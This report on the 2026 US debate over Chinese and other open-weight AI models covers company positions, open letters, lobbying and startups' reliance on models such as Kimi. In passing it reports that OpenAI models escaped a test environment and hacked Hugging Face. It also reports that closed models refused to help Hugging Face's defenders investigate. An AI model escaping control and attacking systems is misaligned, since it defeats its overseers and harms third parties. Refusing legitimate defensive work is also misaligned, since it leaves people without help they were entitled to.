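Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed with its safety claims, particularly that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. This disagreement is the best available explanation for the missing signature, although Amodei did not explicitly give it as the reason. When Axios asked Anthropic for comment for *Anthropic's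 lonely island*, the company pointed to his post.

Anthropic could have signed the open letter with reservations, as companies often do. It is generally more willing than OpenAI to disagree in public, though Axios observed that the two "are not always that far apart". On July 28, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 AI employees, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in a separate petition urging the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI development.

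Amodei's claim that Anthropic never asked the government to ban open-weight models is consistent with his public record, but critics had some reason to suspect the company of wanting more than it admitted. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) recounts that Amodei had argued before July that developers who release a model's weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. A listener could easily take this as an argument for stopping such releases, although it was a warning rather than a request for a government ban.

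### Dean Ball's "dystopian hellscape"

OpenAI's Dean Ball made the most provocative argument against open-weight models in a long post on X on July 17, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had joined OpenAI in July as head of strategic futures. Dellinger (2026) quotes much of the post and harshly criticizes it in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*.

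Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development, because they ultimately "deter further AI capex", or capital spending on things such as data centers. Frontier labs raise billions of dollars for the computers that train each new model, and investors provide the money because they expect customers to pay for the result. By his reasoning, if customers can get something nearly as good without paying the developer, investors expect less income and put in less.

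Ball thought that if open-weight models came to dominate, the state would probably have to pay for the next model. AI would stop being a market product and become a "public good", supplied by the government as "digital public infrastructure". He claimed that every advocate of open-weight models he had met eventually conceded the point. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape".

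The press repeated the phrase widely and sometimes changed its meaning. Semafor described it as a warning about a hellscape "dominated by Chinese open-source tech", but Ball was describing a world in which the state provides AI. His argument does not depend on theft, or even on China, because a free American model or a Chinese model built entirely on original research could also deter investment. His argument would justify discouraging open-weight models in general, which goes much further than Bessent's threat or Amodei's proposals.

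Ball also weakened the case against Moonshot by calling Kimi K3 "a very good model" and saying he did not think distillation could explain away its performance. He wrote that he "might be fine" with the release of weights for models that posed this level of additional risk, and was surprised that the Chinese government allowed it. He thought Chinese labs published their weights mainly because they were behind and few people would pay for a Chinese model that was not among the best. He also suspected that they liked that open-weight models make AI hard to govern at all.

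The post's remark about regulatory risk caused OpenAI the most trouble. Ball expected the administration to take that approach to Chinese models and called it "their best strategy". Sacks took the remark as evidence of what OpenAI wanted, and wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

Over the weekend of July 18 and 19, Ball clarified that he did not favour "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", meaning official pressure without binding rules, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball and OpenAI also said his comments did not reflect the company's official positions. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, still called Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot". Michael objected to Ball's suggestion that government agencies had already sent companies a message by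 blocking their own staff from using Chinese AI. He said those decisions had come from a "democratic process".

The clarification is credible, since a forecast is not a recommendation, but it withdrew only the apparent proposal and left the economic argument in place. That argument is best attributed to Ball rather than to OpenAI, because the company disowned the post and its other spokesmen said quite different things that week.

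### OpenAI's stated policy

OpenAI published its official position six weeks before Kimi K3 came out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing center, before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

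CAISI could not block a release under this plan. The developer would make the final decision, and could release a model without an evaluation if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Anthropic had proposed a stricter system, in which a regulator would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

The two companies had differed similarly over a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. On July 21 OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

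OpenAI's June plan would have done little to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Even if Moonshot had submitted Kimi K3 for testing and it had done badly, CAISI could not have stopped its release. The plan was stricter about government use. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to ban frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that relied on such models for sensitive work.

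OpenAI also wanted the evaluations to cover a system as people use it, including its safeguards. But each host of an open-weight model can add or remove safeguards, so a good result for one host's version would not necessarily apply to another's. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that the government should strengthen chip export controls and close loopholes.

After Kimi K3 came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness." The spokesperson said these advances showed the need for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI saw open-source AI as part of "democratizing access", but only within such a framework. Axios noted that the company had not explained how this would work.

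Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more relaxed about Chinese models than Ball or Anthropic. On July 22, the day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Brockman told Bloomberg it was too early to know whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, Axios reported. When reporters asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue". That suggests he saw better defences as the main remedy, although OpenAI had complained to Congress about distillation in February.

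Reporters pressed Brockman about a ban at a roundtable in New York on July 23. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Brockman said "having more models is a good thing" but did not explicitly oppose a ban. He said that "for any model, it's not really about who creates it," and suggested that a ban might distract from more pressing questions about how to evaluate a model and judge its safety.

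The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which was arguing that the government should worry about powerful AI. That week it had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself.

Brockman also disputed the idea that open models are "magically cheap". He said companies still have to pay for hardware to run them, and that OpenAI was "delighted" that customers had begun to care about price. His argument is in tension with Ball's post, because open models pose much less of a threat to investment in frontier AI if OpenAI can match them on cost.

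In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, that people could run on their own computers. One advantage, he wrote, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". This is much the same effect on investment that worried Ball, except that OpenAI would have been the company giving the model away. The email emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison (2026) republished it on July 20, three days after Ball's post. Altman later said that developing only closed tools had been unwise, and OpenAI has since released open models.

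By signing the open-weights letter, OpenAI publicly sided with Nvidia and Microsoft. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. OpenAI had just been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6. It could sign the letter without giving up any of its June proposals, since a company can oppose restrictions on open-weight models as a class and still want the strongest ones tested.

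### The lobbying reports

News reports of what the two companies told officials in private rest mostly on anonymous sources. The New York Times had five such sources, but two reprints of its article differ in how they describe the lobbying. According to the reprint in The Business Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators "raising concerns about Chinese open-source AI models", while another reprint has them lobbying "to restrict open-source AI models". It is unclear whether The New York Times corrected the sentence or an editor changed it for some other reason.

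The first wording describes a warning about Chinese models, while the second describes a request for restrictions on open-source models from every country, including the United States.

A separate report by The Information supports the weaker wording. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "raising alarms about Chinese open-source models" while the administration prepared a framework for reviewing frontier models, due by August 1, but it does not say that either company asked for a ban on Chinese models. According to the report's unnamed sources, the two companies also wanted government reviews to cover models from competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some of those competitors preferred that the government focus on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they considered the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

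Federal lobbying disclosures give firmer but less specific evidence. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts their combined spending at a record $3.17 million and notes that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. Microsoft and Meta, which signed the open-weights letter, also spent heavily, at $2.69 million and $5.99 million respectively.

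In lobbying filings covering April to June, before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its subjects. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and Treasury. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The filings do not record what anyone said in the meetings. Anthropic also had a separate, urgent reason to talk to the government in June, when Commerce's export controls forced it to take its best models offline.

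In public replies, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on Chinese models, and Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning them. Brockman spoke only for himself, so his answer does not cover what OpenAI's lobbyists discussed. Neither reply contradicts the report that the companies raised concerns about Chinese models, as both had also done in public.

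## Huang, Nadella and the open-weights letter

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the plainest public case for letting American companies use Chinese models when he spoke to Mike Allen of Axios on Tuesday, July 21. Hours earlier, Bessent had said on Fox Business that sanctions were possible. Huang and Allen met in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new phase of a plant that makes AI hardware for Nvidia.

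"These Chinese models are excellent," Huang said, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used." Axios also reported that he thinks American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that if AI is great, then "wherever it comes from, there will be more use".

Huang's argument about competition is known mostly through Axios's paraphrase. According to Axios, he argued that open models expand the market for closed ones by introducing more people to AI, many of whom will later pay for the convenience, reliability and stronger performance of a closed service. In his own words, "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," which he called a "zero possibility".

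The paraphrased argument is plausible, since running a large model is a lot of work and many firms would rather pay someone else to do it, but it doesn't justify "zero possibility". A company that starts with a free model may stay with it or rent it from a cheap host, and the closed labs gain only if they pick up more customers than they lose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, pointed out that Huang had earlier said "China will win the AI race". The two remarks are in tension, though both can be true if he meant that China would lead as a country while American companies stayed in business.

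Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, thought investors had misread Kimi K3 as they had misread DeepSeek the year before. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said.

### Punishing misconduct without banning models

On copying, Huang defended distillation as "fundamental to intelligence". Axios reported that he also thought companies should face consequences for violating privacy or contracts. Axios summarized his position, in its own words, as "Target the misconduct, not the models".

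Huang's position is closer to Bessent's than the headlines suggested. Bessent had threatened companies that steal, and Huang accepted that companies should answer for broken contracts. If Moonshot did collect answers from Claude through fake accounts, it broke Anthropic's terms, and by Huang's standard it should face some consequence, though he did not specify one. A lawsuit by Anthropic would affect an American startup that uses Kimi K3 very differently from a Treasury order freezing Moonshot's assets. Huang gave the interview the day before Kratsios accused Moonshot by name, so he was not responding to that accusation.

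Huang wanted fewer restrictions on both the Chinese labs and Anthropic. He said it was a "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor. If everyone depended on one model, he said, it would be "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". He also wanted Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos, its restricted model for cybersecurity work, to "everyone". "Holding Anthropic back is not in the benefit of the United States," he said.

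His argument for releasing Mythos was weaker. He said open models "are available anyhow", which implies that holding Mythos back achieves little. That would be right if the open models were about as good at hacking, but two days later the British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3, the best of them, was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

A second article from the interview, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, covers Huang's views on regulation in general. He called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He suggested that some companies were hoping for "regulations to their advantage", without naming any. When Allen asked whether he feared the administration would overcorrect, he said yes. Though he was trying to change the administration's mind, he avoided criticising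 the officials who would make the decision, describing Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles as "incredible people".

### What the letter argues

On Friday, July 24, three days after the interview, Huang joined X and shared the open-weights letter in his first post. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes the letter as "shepherded by Microsoft", though Huang's post got much of the attention.

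The original letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opens with the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Its pioneers let anyone study and change their code, which now supports most of the internet. The signatories believe the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Outsiders can test an open-weight model much more freely than a closed one, but they are still mostly testing its behaviour.

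**Access** is the first benefit. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model "without training one from scratch or paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signatories expect organisations to save the most capable models for hard problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. This is a sensible way to control AI spending, but it fits small models better than Kimi K3, which most startups could use only through a host.

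The second is **competition**. If many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, they compete on price and quality, and the signatories expect this to extend to chips, cloud services and applications. They do not explain who would pay to train the next expensive model once competition has driven prices down, which was the point of Dean Ball's post a week earlier. They do ask policymakers to fund some of the inputs, including computing power for startups and researchers. Ball could take that as a small step towards the state-supplied AI he predicted, although it falls far short of the government financing a frontier model.

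The third claim is **customer control**. A company that runs its own copy of a model keeps its data, can adapt the model and cannot get locked into one supplier. This may be the strongest of the three claims because in June, Commerce's export controls forced Anthropic to take its best models offline, and customers who had built products on them lost access overnight. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from outside. The letter does not mention the shutdown, but Willison thought it made the signatories' worry about government restrictions reasonable.

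The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei makes the same two points, but the signatories draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights", because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can be breached and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

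Amodei's objection that these safety claims do not "necessarily" hold was a little unfair. The letter's signatories never used that word, and wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety. They also never directly compared the gains for defenders and attackers, but that omission is a real gap in their argument. Open models do not improve safety if they help attackers more than defenders, an outcome Amodei thought "at least as likely", Forlini reports.

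### What the letter asks for

The signatories asked policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They wanted it to distinguish ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and to address those efforts through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

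The letter never mentions China, Moonshot, Kimi, sanctions or the Entity List. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted on the day that the companies didn't mention China and appealed to American competitiveness instead.

The companies had an obvious political reason not to defend Chinese models by name. On July 17 Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and had presented China as the champion of openness. Lichtenberg thought the overlap with Xi's position created a real problem for the American companies' message. A letter defending Chinese models a week later would have been easy to dismiss as Beijing's argument. The companies did not explain the omission, though, and they may also have left the models out simply because it is much easier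 to get signatures for openness in general than for the right to use Kimi K3.

### What a signature shows

The press generally treated the letter as a statement about Chinese models. Forlini wrote that Huang posted it "to strike down a potential ban". That is a fair reading of Huang, who had explicitly said that American companies should use these models, but it can't safely be applied to everyone who signed.

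Some of the letter's text supports this reading. The signatories define open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run", with no condition about where the developer is based, so a ban on using Chinese models would restrict open models in the ordinary sense of the words. The timing also supports it, because the companies published the letter eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and two days after Bessent's post on X.

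But a company could agree with the whole letter and still want restrictions on Chinese models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions that come later or with better evidence. The stated goal is for the United States to build a strong open ecosystem, and a signatory could believe that keeping Chinese models out would help American developers of open models find customers. The signatories asked for "targeted" remedies for theft, and sanctions on one company that the government has found to be stealing would fit that description. Bessent could have signed most of the letter, since he had said the administration supports open-source models and had limited his threat to theft.

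A signature on the letter therefore shows that the signatory opposes premature restrictions on open-weight models, but not that it opposes sanctions on Moonshot or wants to use Kimi K3. There is other evidence of those views for a few signatories, but not for most. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells AI coding tools, told Forlini that a ban on Chinese models would "create an awful precedent". Catasta also thought the models could "apply some price pressure", and called Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in the company's early tests.

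### From 25 signatories to more than 270

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the original PDF. The largest were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator also signed. Startups on the list that make open models included Reflection and Arcee AI from the US, Mistral from France and Black Forest Labs from Germany.

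Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that afternoon that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed at launch. Amazon had not signed either. On Friday Sam Altman welcomed the letter and wrote that he wanted America to lead in both open-source and proprietary AI, but OpenAI still had not signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both joined over the weekend, despite offering mostly closed models. TechRadar's headline was *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

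By early Monday, July 27, the list had doubled to 50, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). The new signatories included Cisco, Cloudflare, GitHub and the chipmaker AMD, but Amazon had still not signed. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had signed by Tuesday. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, so its signature left Anthropic more isolated.

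Most of the signatories joined in the following week. Willison counted 235 on August 2. The next day, Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total at more than 270, and Microsoft has since stopped accepting new signatories. The later ones include SpaceX, Intel, Databricks, Uber, Spotify and Comcast. Fireworks and Together, two of the hosts that rent out Kimi models, also signed, as did Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker.

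Nvidia's original version of the letter shows that OpenAI, Google and Amazon did not sign on the first day. Microsoft's PDF with the full list of signatories makes it appear that they did, because it has practically the same text and is still dated July 24.

Anthropic, Apple, Oracle and Salesforce are missing from the final list. Anthropic explained its views in Amodei's post. Absence alone does not indicate disagreement. Salesforce, for example, backed a second, more strongly worded statement that Nvidia published on July 27.

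### The executives' posts

Several chief executives added their own endorsements on X, which were mostly short and even more general than the letter.

Huang wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". He added that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". An Nvidia spokesperson told Axios (*X's enduring gravitational pull*, 2026) that Huang had decided himself to start posting, because he believed in open models and because of the recent breach at Hugging Face. Huang later said at a Y Combinator event that the message was "too important to the world" to keep to himself, "and so I overcame my shyness".

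Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called open-weight models "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella Show 'Overwhelming Support'*. He wrote that the companies were outlining a way for these models to strengthen American competitiveness "while protecting national security". The letter does not contain the phrase "national security", so Nadella addressed the administration's main worry more directly than the letter did.

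The evidence that Nadella defended Chinese models is thinner than the evidence for Huang, though press accounts often pair the two. Nadella's quoted remarks about the letter do not mention China. He had earlier argued, as had the head of Palantir, that open-source models running in customers' own data centers would help them control costs, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). In July 2026 the best such models were Chinese, and Microsoft offered some of them to its customers. It is reasonable to infer that Nadella wanted to keep offering them, but this inference should not be presented as his own statement.

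Elon Musk wrote, "Jensen is right … This has my full support" (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). None of his companies had signed the letter at the time, though SpaceX later did. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called open source "a positive and important force for both empowering people and preventing centralization". Musk also shared that post, commenting, "Overwhelming support for open source."

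Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, wrote that he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google". He said Google had "long benefited from open source" and pointed to Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, added that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 300 million times. Because both posts are about Google's own record of open releases, they are good evidence that it wants to be free to release open models, but they show very little about what it thinks of anyone using Moonshot's models.

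### The second letter

On Monday, July 27, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Nvidia published a second statement and launched a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance. The launch partners included Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, an American AI startup. The alliance has since grown to more than a hundred partners.

The first letter covered the whole economy, while Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It is also blunter, saying that sweeping limits on the most advanced open models "would weaken defensive capacity" and could leave too much power with "a few closed providers". The partners asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Their wording rules out a wider set of restrictions than the first letter, which objected only to "premature" ones,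 but it doesn't rule out action against a single company.

The statement's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's staff first tried closed models, which would not help them investigate because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. They ran GLM-5.2 instead and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions. The statement names GLM-5.2 but not its maker or nationality. The model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

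The incident is strong evidence that defenders need some model that will not refuse them in an emergency. An open-weight model is one solution. Another is for Anthropic and OpenAI to give trusted security teams less restricted versions of their models without publishing the weights. The model does not have to be Chinese, since an American open-weight model of the same quality would have worked just as well. Washington's problem was that American companies were not releasing models as good as the best Chinese ones.

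The alliance also promised practical work, which the first letter had not. Nvidia contributed a framework for building AI agents whose behaviour is easier to test and audit. Microsoft listed a system that uses several models to find and prove software bugs, and SpaceXAI said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models. The partners also endorsed closed models alongside open ones, which probably made it easier for companies that sell both to join. Huang had endorsed both in his first X post, but the first letter had not.

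### Huang in Washington

Huang argued for open weights in Washington the next day, July 28, when he met two Democratic senators, Mark Warner of Virginia and Adam Schiff of California. He told reporters afterwards that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety". The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, has the fullest account of the day. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models* (2026) also presents the trip as an effort to calm officials' fears about Chinese competition.

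Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Huang had made a compelling argument. Warner mentioned Kimi and noted that more and more American companies were turning to open-source models. "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle," he said. Warner could doubt that restrictions would work and still think Chinese models were dangerous, but his intelligence role made the remark useful to Huang.

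Huang also met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the meeting, and a person familiar with it confirmed it to Bloomberg. Lutnick was a promising person to see because he was more relaxed about Chinese models than some of his colleagues and his department publishes the Entity List. Commerce was also finishing its framework for reviewing the safety of frontier models. Huang saw President Trump that week too, according to Newsquawk's *The White House does not plan to publicly release its new framework*, which relayed a later Axios report.

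Nvidia would not comment on the Lutnick meeting. Its spokesperson said only that Huang was in town to discuss the company's support for "American leadership in AI, including in open source".

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to Huang's lobbying in private. She had invited him to a public hearing of the Banking Committee in June, and when he would not testify, she complained in a statement that he could not find "even an hour" for public questions from Congress. Huang had shared his views in long interviews and posts, but not under oath, and nobody has published what he told Lutnick or Trump about Chinese models. The public knows equally little about what Anthropic and OpenAI have said in their own lobbying on the subject.

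## Startups and venture investors

Nearly 200 startups wrote to the Trump administration on July 22, two days before Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published the open-weights letter. Jensen Huang had already spoken up for Chinese models, but Politico called the startups' letter the first coordinated effort by Silicon Valley startups to influence the debate, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

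Small companies probably moved first because they relied on open-weight models much more than large companies did. The founders' letter cites a recent survey in which nearly half of the responding companies from Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, ran most of their production work on such models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled only 7.3% of the enterprise AI traffic that the data company Databricks measured in July. The comparison is rough because the survey counts companies and Databricks counts tokens, but the difference is large.

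On April 29, two House committees questioned Airbnb and Anysphere, the startup behind the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). The committees' chairmen said the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The investigation gave founders reason to take it seriously when Axios reported on July 20 that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models.

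### The Little Tech Association's letter

The Little Tech Association, a new group representing startup founders, sent the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with copies to Trump, the vice president and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the text. Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton were the best-known signatories. Kratsios did not accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable until that evening, so the founders were responding to talk of a ban, not to his accusation.

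The founders wrote that American leadership depends on the United States producing the best open-weight models in the world and on American developers keeping access to open models that people elsewhere can already use. The second condition made the news, but the first may matter more in the long run, because a startup that could get an equally good American model would have much less need for a Chinese one. The founders also named Moonshot and Alibaba, which the larger companies avoided doing in their letter.

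The founders appealed to the administration's own policies. Trump's AI Action Plan had supported open-weight models so that startups would not have to depend on closed providers, and a presidential memorandum in June had told national security agencies to use AI from a variety of suppliers. The founders compared a ban to a tax on intelligence, arguing that Americans would pay more and have fewer models while their foreign competitors could still use all of them.

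Most of the safeguards the founders preferred depend on who uses a model and for what. They wanted developers to be free to publish weights unless the government can show that publication is substantially riskier than offering similar access through a hosted service, and that no narrower safeguard would work. For the largest models, they suggested that hosts verify customers, keep logs, limit the rate of requests and turn away prohibited users. These measures could cover a lot of use even after the weights are public, since few companies can run such models themselves.

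The founders accepted stricter rules based on a model's origin for government, national security and critical infrastructure systems. They argued that an ordinary company that hosts or adapts a downloaded model in the United States should face no extra requirements unless a foreign party keeps control, has remote access or can get at the data. They also wanted federal policy to stop model theft, credential fraud and large-scale extraction without consent, so they largely agreed with Anthropic on industrial-scale distillation. They wanted each control to have a stated purpose, a way to measure its results and a review date.

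This proposal is more specific than the open-weights letter and concedes more. A startup that sells to a federal agency or a power company might have to give up Chinese models for that work. The proposal's weak point is the exemption for ordinary companies, which doesn't address a hidden flaw in the weights themselves. The principles also leave unclear whether sanctions on Moonshot alone would count as a targeted safeguard.

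Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, urged policymakers to use a "scalpel rather than sledgehammer", according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026). Under this approach, officials would identify a particular danger and choose the least intrusive measure that deals with it. If they fear that patient records will end up in China, for example, they could forbid hospitals to send records to Chinese servers but still let a rural hospital run a downloaded model on its own machines.

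Suhail Doshi, the founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once. In his view, this would be good for Anthropic because everyone would have to pay for its models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the letter's signatories collectively warned that hundreds of startups would die, but the translated letter contains no such number, so the figure is best attributed to Doshi.

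White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the administration was stepping up its commitment to innovation to extend the country's technological lead, according to iFeng's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026). She neither confirmed nor ruled out a ban.

### How a startup builds on a Chinese model

Cursor, Anysphere's coding product, shows how deep the dependence can go. *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, by the venture investor Tunguz, describes how Anysphere took Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and trained it further to make Composer, the coding model inside Cursor. In this process, which developers call post-training, a company downloads a model's weights, collects examples of the work it wants done, and adjusts the weights until the model does that work better. It then runs the new model on servers and connects it to its product. Moonshot had already paid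 for the most expensive stage, training a capable general model.

Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, did something similar on a smaller scale. It trained Kimi 2.6 on examples of good answers and tested it on 100 legal tasks. Tunguz reports that the share of tasks the model passed in full rose from 11% to 15%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus passed 14%. A one-task lead means almost nothing, but the difference in cost is more meaningful, since the tasks cost $84 with the adapted Kimi model and $954 with Opus.

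If Anysphere had to replace Kimi in Cursor, it would keep its training examples, its tests and most of its software. But the improvements from post-training are in Kimi's weights, and they can't simply be copied into a different model. Anysphere would have to choose a new base model, train it, check that it had not become worse at something customers rely on, and adjust the product around it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, wrote that replacing adapted models can take months of work. Switching would be much easier for a startup that rents an unmodified Chinese model from an American host. It might only need to change a line or two of code, though testing the product again would take longer.

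The House investigation documented the use of Chinese models in more detail at Airbnb, which is no longer a startup. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on American infrastructure, and that its assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a measure that only stopped payments to China would not have affected them.

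### Investors who opposed restrictions

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist long associated with the firm Benchmark, argued that restrictions would confine American users. Developers in Berlin or Singapore could still download the models that an American rule barred Americans from using. The Little Tech Association's founders made much the same point, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei in his July 27 post. This argument doesn't count against a rule meant to protect American companies from a dangerous model.

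In July, David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI czar, accused the closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. In August he repeated his charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). By this he meant that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

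Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading labs and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. His answer is fair for startups that train modest models of their own, but much less so for those that use someone else's very large model. Kimi K3 is unlikely to qualify as a small model, so a testing rule could make it unavailable to a ten-person company that was itself exempt.

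Sacks's charge about motive is harder to prove. Dean Ball's post lends it some support, and both Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a ban, but Amodei has denied ever seeking one and the reports of private lobbying are ambiguous. Sacks was at least consistent, since he also objected in June when the administration was restricting access to American models, including Anthropic's. He wrote that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

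Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* is more candid about motives on both sides. "Everyone in this fight is self-interested," the venture firm wrote. It argued that the model is the product for a few frontier labs but a cost or a building block for everyone else, so most companies, like their customers, want cheaper AI and an easy way to switch suppliers. That is mostly right, although those customers may also want someone to fund the development of better AI.

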